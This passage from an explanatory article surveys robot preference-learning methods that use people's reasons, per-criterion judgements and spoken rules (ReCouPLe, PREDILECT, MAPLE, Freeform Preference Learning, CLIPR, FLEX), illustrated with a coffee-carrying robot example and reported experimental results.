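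The learner relied more on colour when the robot had to work from camera images instead of a list of each cube's size, colour and position. When the robot learned picking and pushing, accuracy in picking after the swap was 16.7% without reasons, which is so far below 50% that the learner must have been consistently following the colour. The extra penalty raised accuracy to 29.0%, and the strict version raised it to 70.7%. With four tasks, the extra penalty reached 80.7% and the strict version 96.0%, so even the penalty, the cruder way of using reasons, sometimes works.

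Reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed. In picking, 200 comparisons per task with reasons led to 73.3% accuracy, while 2,000 without them led to only 69.3%. Not every comparison needed a reason, since the strict version still scored 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had one. But every reason in this experiment made the same point, so a quarter of them contained everything that the full set did. People who choose for many different reasons would probably have to explain themselves more often. Accuracy in picking rose to 86.7% when the reasons were phrased in 16 different ways, including some that mentioned the misleading colour, such as "red cube is larger".

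### Carrying reasons over to a new task

If several tasks share the same reasons, a robot might be able to judge a task it has no comparisons for. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that moves a puck. The arm learned to push the puck to a goal, to push it past a wall, and to lift it past a wall. The new task was to lift the puck to a goal with no wall. Some reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly", apply both with and without the wall. In principle, the learner could start from lifting past a wall and remove whatever distinguishes pushing past a wall from pushing to a goal.

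On the new task, a learner trained on comparisons alone was 54.7% accurate, and adding the reasons as an extra penalty raised this to 55.3%. The strict version of ReCouPLe reached 66.3% and the relaxed version 62.7%. These gains are modest, given that guessing would score 50%, and each figure rests on only 100 test pairs. The strict version also reduced accuracy on one of the training tasks, pushing the puck past a wall, from 89.3% to 84.3%. Still, robots trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded at the new task up to twice as often as robots trained on the alternatives.

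### What one reason leaves out

No person gave a reason in any of these experiments, and no physical robot took part. In the cube tasks, a program attached a true reason to each comparison. In the puck tasks, it used the known reward function to work out how many points each component, such as a firm grip, contributed to the winner's lead. It then drew a reason at random, with probability

P(reason j) = e^(points from j) / (sum of e^(points) over all possible reasons)

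The largest contribution was the most likely to be chosen as the reason, but smaller ones could also be chosen. This sensibly imitates someone who usually mentions the main cause and sometimes a lesser one. Real people may be less reliable, since the reasons they give don't always match what caused their choice.

Even an honest reason can lead the strict version to learn the wrong trade-off. The coffee drinker preferred trajectory A to B although it took 8 seconds longer. By the weights in the previous section, the extra clearance added 5 points to A's score and the delay subtracted 2. "B went too close to my laptop" is true and names the main cause. But if the part along the reason represents clearance and the remainder represents time, the strict version pushes the 2 points for time towards zero. The robot would learn to protect the laptop but not that this person minds waiting. The relaxed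 version would accept the same comparison, because clearance accounts for more of A's lead than time does.

Hwang and colleagues likewise recommend the strict version when a few recurring reasons explain most choices, and the relaxed one when the reasons vary. They tested the second case on two pushing tasks in which the background colour was misleading and the program gave four or five different reasons per task. After they swapped the backgrounds, the relaxed version scored 79.3% and 90.0%, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version. A learner trained on both tasks without reasons scored 36.7% and 22.7%.

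### Earlier methods and their lists of features

Researchers were asking people for reasons well before language models could read them. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, used a multiple-choice question. After each comparison of two ways of driving a simulated car, the program asked which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. It assumed that people usually name the feature that contributed the most:

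P(person names feature f) = e^(k × weight of f × difference in f) / (sum of the same term over all features)

Here the difference is how far apart the two trajectories are on that feature, regardless of which is higher, and k reflects how reliably the person answers. In the coffee example, A and B differ by 5 units of clearance and 8 seconds. The coffee drinker has weights of 1 for clearance and −0.25 for duration, so with k = 1 they would name the laptop more than 99% of the time. Someone who ignores the laptop and likes slow robots might have weights of 0 for clearance and 0.25 for duration, and would name the laptop only 12% of the time. Both people would probably choose A, so we could hardly tell them apart from the comparison alone.

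Basu and colleagues tested the method with ten students, who each answered 20 comparisons with the extra question about features and 20 without it. When the students later saw how the resulting cars drove in new situations, they preferred the one that had learned from the extra answers 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people's comparisons also became more consistent when they had to name a feature, possibly because the program then chose trajectories that differed in only a few ways. In simulation, letting people skip the feature question when they were unsure helped. The method works only if designers already have a complete list of features that ordinary people can understand. This study used seven, including speed and distance from other cars.

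*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out. When someone explains a choice by mentioning certain features, the method assumes that the others were irrelevant to it. It then swaps the values of the irrelevant features between the two options to create new comparisons with the same winner. If the coffee drinker mentions only the laptop, the program can swap the durations of A and B. In the new comparison, 60 cm of clearance in 12 seconds is preferred to 10 cm in 20 seconds, and the coffee drinker would certainly agree.

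This deals with causal confusion. The winner is slower in the original comparison and faster in the new one, so slowness no longer predicts which trajectory wins. But this approach has the same weakness as a strictly neutral remainder. The best fit to these two comparisons gives time a weight of exactly zero, so the robot again concludes that this person doesn't mind waiting.

The method also asks people to compare the options one feature at a time. Peng and colleagues tested it on choosing mushrooms with six features and flights with eight. For the flights, they used a language model to match people's written descriptions to the list of features. In both tasks, the learner needed fewer examples than with comparisons of whole options alone, and in the mushroom task the advantage was greatest when few features mattered. A study of the mushroom task with 36 people gave similar results, though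 the participants applied a scoring rule from the researchers instead of their own tastes. The method needs a complete list of features, a reward that adds up feature by feature, and options whose features can be swapped.

In PREDILECT, the method of Holk and colleagues, a language model turns each typed remark into entries such as "speed, low, good", which give a feature, its level and the person's judgement. The program then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest. It raises the learned reward for that stretch if the judgement was good and lowers it if it was bad. This also helps identify which part of a clip the person liked, which comparisons of whole clips don't show.

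In simulation, PREDILECT learned faster from 200 comparisons with reasons than the usual method did from 400 without them. However, a program supplied these reasons, and its hints were very generous, pointing out stretches where a running figure was fast or a reaching arm was near its target. This is almost exactly what the two tasks reward. The study with real people is more persuasive. Holk and colleagues used data from 40 participants recruited online, half of whom could add reasons, and collected 400 comparisons from each half. The robot that learned with reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the other. Participants who could add reasons did so for 61% of their preferences, though explaining was optional.

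The researchers could also choose which reasons to use. When they kept only those about safety, the robot stayed farther from people than the one trained on comparisons. But PREDILECT can use only reasons that fit its list of features, which here contained distance to the goal, distance to humans and speed. The remark about people and walls in the first section therefore produced no entry for walls.

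Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combine comparisons and language in a single belief about a person's weights:

belief in a set of weights ∝ fit with the comparisons × fit with the person's words

The program uses the choice formula to measure how well a set of weights fits the person's comparisons. To measure the fit with the person's words, it has a language model read everything the person has said and propose several sets of weights, then treats sets close to these proposals as more likely. If the proposals are poor, the comparisons can shift the probability toward other sets.

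The researchers tested MAPLE with simulated people. After five answers about driving routes, a learner that used only comparisons predicted 79% of new choices correctly, while MAPLE predicted between 85% and 88%, depending on the language model. In a set of household tasks, the comparison-only learner predicted 82% correctly and MAPLE between 83% and 92%. Language helped most when there were few answers, because the comparison-only learner began to catch up as it received more answers about routes.

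These results are weaker evidence for attaching reasons to choices than they seem. The simulated people began with a general instruction, for example that they wanted safe and scenic routes and cared little about time. In the route task, their later remarks only clarified what type of car they had, and they added these remarks to just a fifth of their answers. Most of the improvement in that task therefore probably came from the instruction. The household tasks are a better test because the simulated person named whatever had influenced the choice most.

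MAPLE also relies on a list of concepts, ten for routes and five for household tasks, and on a way of measuring each one. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose new concepts when a person mentions something that isn't on the list, but they leave the problem open.

ReCouPLe doesn't use a list, so a remark about walls would at least give it a direction to work with. But lists have an advantage too, because an engineer has already defined how to measure a feature like PREDILECT's "distance to humans" in metres. ReCouPLe has to learn from examples what a sentence refers to, and a reason that comes up only once, in a single task, gives it very little to learn from.

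## The case for letting people name what they compare

A reason such as "B went too close to my laptop" explains a choice the person has already made by weighing everything at once. Some researchers think that "which is better overall?" is a poor question for long tasks, and that robots would learn more if people named their own criteria and picked a winner on each.

A robot arm might make two attempts at putting a piece of toast on a plate. In one, it grabs the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it correctly uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may well disagree about which attempt is better overall, and one person might answer differently on different days, but almost anyone could easily say which attempt was cleaner and which one dropped the toast. The overall answer depends on how much hygiene matters compared with dropping things, but the robot sees only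 the answer and not how the person weighed the two.

In Freeform Preference Learning, a method that roboticists introduced in June 2026, an annotator watches two videos side by side, types in the criteria that seem relevant, such as speed or carefulness, and marks a winner or a tie on each. Each criterion is called an axis.

### How the robot learns from several axes

A single reward model covers all the axes. For the real robot, the team used a vision-language model, which takes frames from the video and a text question such as "What is the score for speed?" and produces a number for each moment. The program then adds up these numbers. Because the axis is a phrase in the question, judgements about "fast" and "speed" can train the same network.

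The training penalty is the one for ordinary comparisons, applied to one axis at a time. If trajectory W beat trajectory L on axis k,

penalty = −log( e^R(W, k) / (e^R(W, k) + e^R(L, k)) )

where R(W, k) is W's total score on that axis. Training lowers this penalty across all the judgements and ignores ties.

Suppose the coffee drinker compares trajectory A, which kept 60 cm from the laptop and took 20 seconds, with B, which kept 10 cm and took 12. They type "care around the laptop" and "speed". A wins on care and B wins on speed. A half-trained reward model might score the two like this:

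| Axis | Score for A | Score for B | Person's choice | Probability the model gives that choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.5 | −0.5 | A | 88% | 0.13 |
| Speed | 0.2 | −0.2 | B | 40% | 0.91 |

The model has speed backwards, and most of the penalty comes from that mistake, so training will mainly correct it. If the model had only "A over B" to learn from, the mistake would have gone unnoticed. ReCouPLe uses reasons to address this problem, which is called causal confusion.

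Freeform Preference Learning keeps the axis scores separate, whereas most methods would merge them into one reward. The program scores every trajectory on every axis and converts the scores into standard deviations above or below the average. It then adds them to the robot's instruction for that trajectory, so an instruction to put toast on the plate might include speed 0.5, smoothness −0.8 and hygiene −2.1. The policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, learns to reproduce each trajectory when given its instruction. Even bad attempts are useful, because they teach the policy what behaviour goes with low scores. When the robot is in use, someone types in the scores they want, and the policy produces the kind of behaviour that had similar scores in training.

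### What the robots learned

The team tested the method on a real robot arm with four tasks: setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts and putting a cube into a particular bowl. The results table shows how often each method succeeded.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
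| Overall comparisons, same number of video pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs to match the number of judgements | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

(For the shorts, matching the number of judgements would have cost too much, so the team instead spent more annotation time on overall comparisons than on the axes.)

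The method's average is 38 percentage points above that of imitation, the next best. The cube task inflates this lead, because the other methods could not be told which of the three bowls to use, and a robot choosing at random would be right a third of the time. Without that task, the lead is still 33 points. The most striking result is that the preference learner given overall comparisons plated the toast in only 10% of attempts, even though both kinds of preference learner trained their policies in the same way and had about the same number of judgements to learn from.

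The advantage nearly disappeared in one of the two simulated tasks, in which the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 84% of attempts, and training on the same number of overall comparisons led to success in 79%. With standard errors of nine and six points, that difference could easily be chance. The axes in this task were whether the order was right, whether each object reached its box and whether each was dropped. These are all parts of one obvious idea of success, so an overall comparison lost little information by combining them.

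In the other simulated task, a robot placed a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow trips to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. When the team asked for the right peg at high speed, the policy trained on separate axes succeeded every time, in about 253 steps. The policy trained on matched overall comparisons succeeded 95% of the time but took 392 steps. Separate axes let the robot combine "right peg" with "fast", which it had never seen together. When the team switched the goal to the left peg, the policy trained on overall comparisons still succeeded 96% of the time, but was again much slower. The axes mainly improved speed in this task, so the cube task is better evidence that they help people steer a robot towards a different goal.

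Annotators also produced each label about 1.85 times as fast as with the overall question, since they could watch a pair once and answer several questions about it. On the toast task, 295 pairs yielded 1,477 axis judgements, or about five per pair, so at that speed each pair would take about 2.7 times as long as with one overall question. In Peng and colleagues' mushroom study, the 12 people who judged every feature as well as the whole also took longer, and they felt more frustrated than the 12 who made only overall comparisons.

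None of this shows directly that judgements on single criteria are more accurate, because nobody knows the right answer to "which plated the toast better?" *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) could check accuracy because it used a known reward function for walking robots. Its judge, a language model rather than a person, ranked 63% of pairs correctly when asked for one overall verdict. Asked about each criterion separately, it got 88% right for following the commanded speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. But when it was asked for all three rankings in a single prompt, it got only 67% right for speed and 67% for stability. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving each criterion its own prompt and asking several times.

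### Do people name the right axes?

The roboticists fixed the criteria in advance for the table and cube tasks, so those results support judging criteria one by one but aren't evidence about letting people choose them. The team's descriptions of the shorts task conflict on whether the criteria were fixed. Only the toast task clearly let annotators choose their own. They used 41 different labels, many of them synonyms, which the team sorted into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up about once per pair. A designer would surely have thought of speed, but might not have thought of hygiene.

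People can also change their criteria as the robot improves. With the shorts, annotators first cared whether each fold happened. Once folding was reliable, they cared about wrinkles and alignment. With a fixed questionnaire, they would have kept answering questions about the folds. However, each trained policy accepts only a fixed set of axes, so the robot can't act on a new axis until it is retrained.

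A bigger worry is that people forget criteria that matter to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students, who had recently chosen a business school themselves, to list everything relevant to that choice, then showed them a list of 28 possible objectives. The 62 students who completed the exercise correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, and more than half of these were missing from their own lists. Among the students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one.

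Watching a video probably helps, since a dropped piece of toast is hard to overlook. Designers could also show annotators suggestions after they have written their own lists, as Bond and colleagues did. But critics of the overall question tend to miss one of its advantages, which is that someone who picks A over B reacts to everything they noticed, including things they would never think to put into words. If they are asked to name what they compare and list only speed and care, their other concerns are lost.

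### What a sentence reveals about a trade-off

Judging each axis separately doesn't reveal trade-offs, even though the case for axes began with the complaint that overall comparisons hide them. In the coffee example, the trade-off is a/b, where a is the weight on 10 cm of clearance and b is the penalty for each second.

When the coffee drinker says that A was more careful and B was faster, the robot learns that they recognise care and speed. If it assumes they want more of both, it also knows that a and b are positive. But it doesn't learn how much time they would trade for clearance, because somebody who would wait a minute for 10 cm would give the same two answers as somebody who wouldn't wait a second. The plain choice "A over B" gives the robot more information, because it shows that 50 cm of clearance was worth at least 8 seconds. This is a good reason to keep the overall comparison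 alongside the judgements about features, as Peng and colleagues do.

An explanation can do much better if it mentions an amount. The table compares several things that the coffee drinker might say.

| Answer or remark | What follows for the weights | Extra seconds accepted for 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| "B went too close to my laptop" | a > 0 | Unknown |
| A wins on care, B wins on speed | a > 0 and b > 0 | Unknown |
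| "A over B" | 5a > 8b | More than 1.6 |
| "I would wait ten seconds more to have A's clearance instead of B's" | 5a ≥ 10b | At least 2 |
| "But I wouldn't wait thirty" | 5a < 30b | Less than 6 |
| "Twenty seconds is my limit" | 5a = 20b | 4 |

The remark about ten seconds sets the same minimum as ranking all three coffee trajectories did. The last remark alone gives the four-second trade-off that earlier took three scores to work out. Words can therefore express a trade-off as precisely as scores can, but only if they mention both things being compared and an amount. "Too close" doesn't do this, and neither do most of the things people say to a robot without prompting.

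A robot can act sensibly with only a range. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, review methods from decision analysis that turn statements like these into limits on the weights. If one option is best under every set of weights within the limits, the robot can choose it. Suppose the robot knows only that this person would accept between two and six seconds of delay for 10 cm of extra clearance. Gaining 30 cm is then worth between 6 and 18 seconds to them, so the robot should take a detour that gains 30 cm and adds 5 seconds. If the detour adds 9 seconds, the limits don't determine which route is better. One rule that Salo and Hämäläinen describe is to pick the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Taking the detour could waste at most the equivalent of 3 seconds, while refusing it could lose up to 9, so the robot should take it. This is the right choice for this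 person, whose true rate of four seconds makes 30 cm worth 12 seconds.

Statements about importance are more likely to mislead. Suppose the coffee drinker says that the laptop matters twice as much as time. They may mean that the whole difference in clearance between A and B, 50 cm, matters twice as much as the whole difference in duration, 8 seconds. Then 5a = 16b, and they would accept 3.2 extra seconds for 10 cm more clearance. On a larger desk, where clearance varies by a full metre, the same words would imply only 1.6 seconds. The person would have to say "four times as much" to express the same trade-off. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports experiments in which people adjusted their judgements too little when the range changed. Robots that translate speech into weights, as some navigation systems do,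 can reproduce this error even if they interpret the sentence perfectly. It is safer to ask people how many extra seconds they would accept for 10 cm more clearance.

### Who makes the trade-off when the robot runs

Freeform Preference Learning never merges its axes, so someone has to make the trade-off later by choosing the target scores. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot asks for care 1 and speed 1. If careful trips were always slow in the training data, the robot has no example of both together and no information about which to give up. The owner could ask for care 1 and speed −0.5 instead, but would have to work out that trade-off without help from the judgements collected earlier. The scores are also hard to choose because their units depend on the training data. "Speed 1" means one standard deviation faster than the average training trajectory.

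The team acknowledges that someone must choose suitable targets and leaves automating the choice to future work. It answers the broader objection by arguing that separate axes let people steer the robot without retraining it. The cube robot could switch bowls on request, which a policy with one fixed reward could not do. For the same reason, two people who disagree about speed and care could share one coffee robot and each set their own targets.

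This is a good answer when people want different things on different occasions and are there to say so. It is less convincing for a robot that works alone. A person who accepts four extra seconds for 10 cm more clearance can apply that rate in any room, but a robot told to aim for a speed value of −0.5 has been told to go fairly slowly, even in a room where one route is both quick and well clear of the laptop.

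Steering a robot strongly along one axis can also harm a quality that nobody scored. *PrefPI* (2026) steered pretrained robot policies towards faster behaviour in simulation and gained about 25% to 38% in speed, but more aggressive steering reduced task success by 20% to 30%. On real robots, it nearly doubled speed while keeping success above 90%. Other systems avoid the problem by handling a single axis. *TacStyle* (2026), which adjusts how a robot touches things, leaves combined requests such as "wipe firmly but slowly" to later work.

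Designers can instead combine the axes themselves. Chen and colleagues do this with weights of 1.5 for following the commanded speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 or 0.25 for smoothness, depending on the terrain. The language model's judgements determine the score on each axis, but the designers alone set the weights. Chen and colleagues found that the exact weights made little difference as long as the more influential criteria had larger ones. That is more reassuring for walking, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, than it would be for coffee, where the aim is to learn how long a particular person will wait.

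### Preferences without an exchange rate

Some requests rank one goal above another, with no exchange rate between them. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, describe a delivery robot that should keep off the lawn unless the only other way is over a kerb it can't climb. Getting past the kerb matters more than sparing any amount of grass.

A weighted sum can't guarantee that a robot will always avoid an impassable kerb. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each metre of lawn and 20 points for the kerb. The robot will rightly cross 10 metres of lawn to avoid the kerb, but if the detour crosses 30 metres, it will drive at the kerb. The designer could raise the kerb penalty to 100, but that would work only until a detour crossed more than 100 metres of lawn.

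Jia and How's robot follows the order of priorities directly. It generates several possible paths and adjusts each one to spare the lawn, while correcting any adjustment that would make the path harder to drive. It then discards every path that is less drivable than the best by more than a small tolerance, and keeps the remaining paths that cross the least lawn. In simulated deliveries, this followed users' preferences substantially better than weighted sums that the researchers had tuned. In simulated tasks for a robot arm, where attempts differed less on each priority, a well-chosen fixed weight worked just as well.

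## The case for learning from words instead of scores

The delivery robot's priorities fit into one sentence: keep off the lawn unless the only other way is over a kerb it can't climb. That sentence also covers lawns and kerbs that nobody has rated. The main argument for learning from words is that a stated rule or motive applies to new situations like these, while a score concerns a trajectory that somebody has watched. Some researchers therefore want robots to learn mainly from what people say.

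### Descriptions and instructions

Sumers and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form in their mushroom study. Their model has nine kinds of mushroom, each with a colour and a texture. Green adds 2 points and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and being red or plain is worth 0. A guide sees a patch with three kinds and makes one remark to a listener, who then chooses a mushroom there and in later patches that the guide can't see.

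The remark can be an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "green is worth 2". The listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the listener rules out every set of values that conflicts with it and favours whatever now looks best. If the listener visits H patches in total,

value of a remark = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a later patch

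Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1 point, a plain red one worth 0 and a plain blue one worth −2. A listener told "Take the spotted red one" gets 1 point here but averages 0.25 per later patch, because only a third of those patches contain that mushroom. A listener told "Green is worth 2" has to guess here, because none of the mushrooms are green, and gets −0.33 on average. In later patches, the same listener averages about 1.28 per patch.

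| Later patches | Total after the instruction | Total after the description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.50 |

The researchers then had 99 people guide imaginary tourists who would visit zero, one or three further patches. The guides picked their remarks from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists with no further patches and descriptions for the rest, much as the model predicts. A listener that took the remarks literally would earn an average of 0.79 points out of a possible 1.75 in a later patch, while one that also considered why the guide chose each remark would earn 0.94. For example, the second listener generalises cautiously from an instruction, because an instruction suggests that the guide is thinking mainly of the patch in view.

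These descriptions had an advantage over ordinary speech because each one contained an exact value and the listener knew precisely what "spotted" meant. The study also compared two kinds of language with each other but did not test either against scores.

### What a motive adds to a preference

The earlier example used an empty cup to distinguish a person who feared for their property from one who was distracted by the robot arm. Other changes in the room can distinguish other motives. Suppose one person in an office fears spills and another worries about privacy, because the robot has a camera and the laptop screen shows medical records. While the cup is full and the laptop is open, both score every trajectory exactly as the coffee drinker did.

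Once the cup is empty, the person who fears spills gains nothing from trajectory A's extra clearance. That person now prefers B by two points, which is what A loses for taking 8 seconds longer. The person who wants privacy still prefers A by three points.

| Situation | Fear of spills | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cup, open laptop | Take the short route | Keep away |
| Full cup, closed laptop | Keep away | Take the short route |
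| Empty cup, medical records printed on paper | Take the short route | Keep away |

Ratings with empty cups and closed laptops would also tell the two people apart but, as with ties, somebody would first have to guess that it matters whether the cup is full and the laptop is open. The explanation "I don't want coffee on my keyboard" removes the need to guess, though it shows only when clearance matters, not how much.

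The philosophical case rests on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. On this view, preferences are evidence about values and a useful proxy for them, but not the goal itself. In the office example, "A over B" stops being a good proxy for both people's values once the coffee is gone.

Explanations also show whether a person is judging something good of its kind or preferring it all things considered. Someone who is late for a meeting might think that A was the better way to carry coffee and still want B this morning. A score of 8 out of 10 doesn't show which judgement the person was making.

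This is a good argument for asking people about their reasons, but it only weakly supports ignoring their choices. If preferences are evidence about values, a robot that discards scores loses evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves want to reinterpret preference-based methods and say they don't reject all of them.

### Writing rules from a conversation

The most direct way to use people's statements is to write them down and have a language model follow them. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) does this with a system called CLIPR, which handles requests with several correct answers, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich" in a kitchen with iced tea, water and coffee.

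A language model starts with about ten example requests and the options for each, but not the user's choices. It looks for differences between the options that the conversation hasn't covered yet, such as temperature, and asks the user about one of them. It repeats this until it judges that it has enough information or runs out of questions. Then it writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and uses the list for every later request.

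Some of the rules may be wrong, so CLIPR tracks how often its decisions match what the user wanted. After the first few batches of requests, it may ask another question only if accuracy falls unusually far, which in the main experiments meant 1.5 standard deviations below the average so far. For example, if the average were 80% and the standard deviation 10 points, accuracy would have to fall below 65%. CLIPR adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well on the requests it has handled since the last revision. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

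CLIPR learns rules from conversation, but it still needs the user's choices to track its accuracy. The user must either accept each decision or name the better option.

The researchers tested CLIPR on kitchen requests, putting away household objects and fetching things. The table shows how often each method picked the option the user preferred, averaged over four language models.

| What the model used | Kitchen | Putting away | Fetching |
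|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| The full conversation, with no rules | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| The user's corrections to its choices | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| CLIPR's rules | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

Turning the conversation into rules clearly helped, but learning from words wasn't always better than learning from choices. A model shown the user's preferred options in the examples got 82.8% of the kitchen requests right, about the same as CLIPR. It got only 27.4% right in fetching, where the user had strict rankings such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. A person can state such a ranking in a few seconds, but a handful of examples can easily miss part of it.

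Another language model played the user in these experiments. It had a fixed list of preferences and was told not to add explanations or justifications. The results are therefore evidence for using stated rules, but they provide little evidence about motives.

Another advantage of rules in plain language is that any model can read them. When the researchers gave each model rules that another had written, many of those rules worked about as well as the model's own, and some worked better. A learned reward function is much harder to move from one system to another, and its owner can't read it to check for mistakes.

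Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people, who answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. On scenarios similar to the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the method that kept the full conversation and 61.4% for the one that learned from corrections. On new kinds of scenarios, some of which had nothing to do with kitchens, the figures were 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%, in the same order.

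Surprisingly, every method did better in unfamiliar situations, probably because the new scenarios were easier to guess. In a version with simulated users, a model with no information about the user was right 78.7% of the time on the new scenarios but only 55.4% on the familiar ones. CLIPR's rules did carry over to the new scenarios, as proponents of learning from words would expect, but this test left little room to improve on common-sense guesses.

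### What a correction implies

CLIPR picks from a list of options, but a robot arm has to decide how to move, so a person's remark has to change its reward function. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a person's corrections to edit the list of features in that function.

Suppose a person tells the robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the current features cover the complaint. If they don't, it adds one, the distance from the laptop, and writes code to measure it. Next it infers a broader intention behind the remark, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and rewrites the feature to cover phones and calculators too. Finally it removes any features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations,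 using a formula like the one for comparisons, in which people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher rewards.

The researchers tested FLEX on seven simulated navigation problems that required different combinations of these edits. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best, FLEX scored 0.91 on the problem that only involved broadening a feature and at least 0.99 on the others. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. A language model asked to rewrite the whole list at once scored erratically, from 0.64 to 0.99.

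In another test, a simulated arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball and received five corrections in a row while the objects around it changed. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections toward a goal the researchers had set. They rated FLEX higher than the method that only adds features, both on task performance and on understanding what they meant. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the rival methods moved it erratically. When the researchers later combined the same corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward.

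The broadening step shows why the motive matters. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" implies that the concern is liquid damage, so extending the rule to other electronics is sensible. If someone who cares about privacy says "keep away from my laptop", the same extension would make the robot avoid calculators while its camera still passed over printed medical records. When people leave out their motive, the language model uses its default assumptions instead. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX relies on common sense and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

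FLEX also ignores amounts. If a person says "stay even further away from the laptop", the weight doesn't change. The researchers chose this because they think language is better for identifying features and demonstrations are better for weighing them. On their view, words need to be combined with another kind of data.

### From rules to weights

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gets the weights from words as well. Its robot moves through rooms with people in them. The navigation program takes four weights between 0 and 1, one each for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people and speed. The researchers trained the program to work with different weights, so it can change its behaviour without retraining.

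A vision-language model first describes the camera image, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is there. When a person comments on the robot's behaviour, a language model turns the comment into a rule and stores it with the circumstances in which it applies. The same model can change or delete earlier rules that conflict with the new one. Another language model then selects the rules that fit the current scene and converts them into the four weights. If someone has asked the robot to keep clear of people, the weight on distance from people rises to 0.8 or more when the camera shows a person, but it doesn't have to rise in an empty room. A reward function with fixed weights on the same four features couldn't adjust to the scene in this way.

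To test the conversion, the researchers wrote down the weights they considered right for 27 scenes. The best of four language models was off by 0.10 on average and the worst by 0.44. Even an error of 0.10 can matter, because if two weights should both be 0.5 but come out as 0.6 and 0.4, one counts 1.5 times as much as the other instead of equally. The target weights were the researchers' own interpretation of what people had said, so the test doesn't measure how much distance those people would give up for speed.

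In the user study, 24 people described how they would like a robot to move through several pictured rooms, then rated the rules and explanations that two language models produced. The better model's rules averaged 6.35 out of 7 for how easy they were to interpret, and its explanations averaged 5.88 for how easy they were to understand. But no robot used the resulting weights during the study, so people judged the rules without seeing the motion they would produce. Someone can approve a rule about keeping a comfortable distance and still find the robot's detours unreasonable.

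The researchers tested the motion separately, with a real robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. When they asked it to stay away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket.

When asked for efficiency in the kitchen, the robot took a 9% shorter route, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. These averages imply that the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14. The system treats "efficiency" as a short route, whereas most people who ask for it presumably want the robot to arrive sooner. If they had watched both trips and picked one, the misunderstanding would have been obvious.

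The system also depends on detecting what its rules mention. The model that describes the scene identified the type of room in 98.6% of 70 test images but found only 53.6% of the objects. A rule about fragile bottles has no effect if the robot misses the bottles. Describing a scene and updating the weights took about 13 seconds in the robot tests, roughly as long as a trip across the office.

### When a word means twelve things

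A common objection is that general statements are vaguer than choices, and the trouble with "efficiency" is one example. A person who picks A over B has expressed a definite preference, even if it covers only two trajectories. Instructions like "be respectful" or "be careful" leave the robot to guess what the person means.

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) studied how much people differ over what "respectful" means. They asked 21 people whether a simulated farmer behaved respectfully on a small grid where four farmers each own an orchard. Between them, the participants relied on 12 features. Many cared whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, while others looked at whether it took its neighbours' apples or picked up garbage before eating. Some thought trespassing was fine if the neighbour had done it first.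 One person used a single feature, three used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set.

Because of this variety, a neural network trained on 630 pooled labels from all 21 people did no better than guessing. The objection that words are vague also applies to scores when people rate a value, such as how "respectful" a behaviour is, instead of simply saying what they like.

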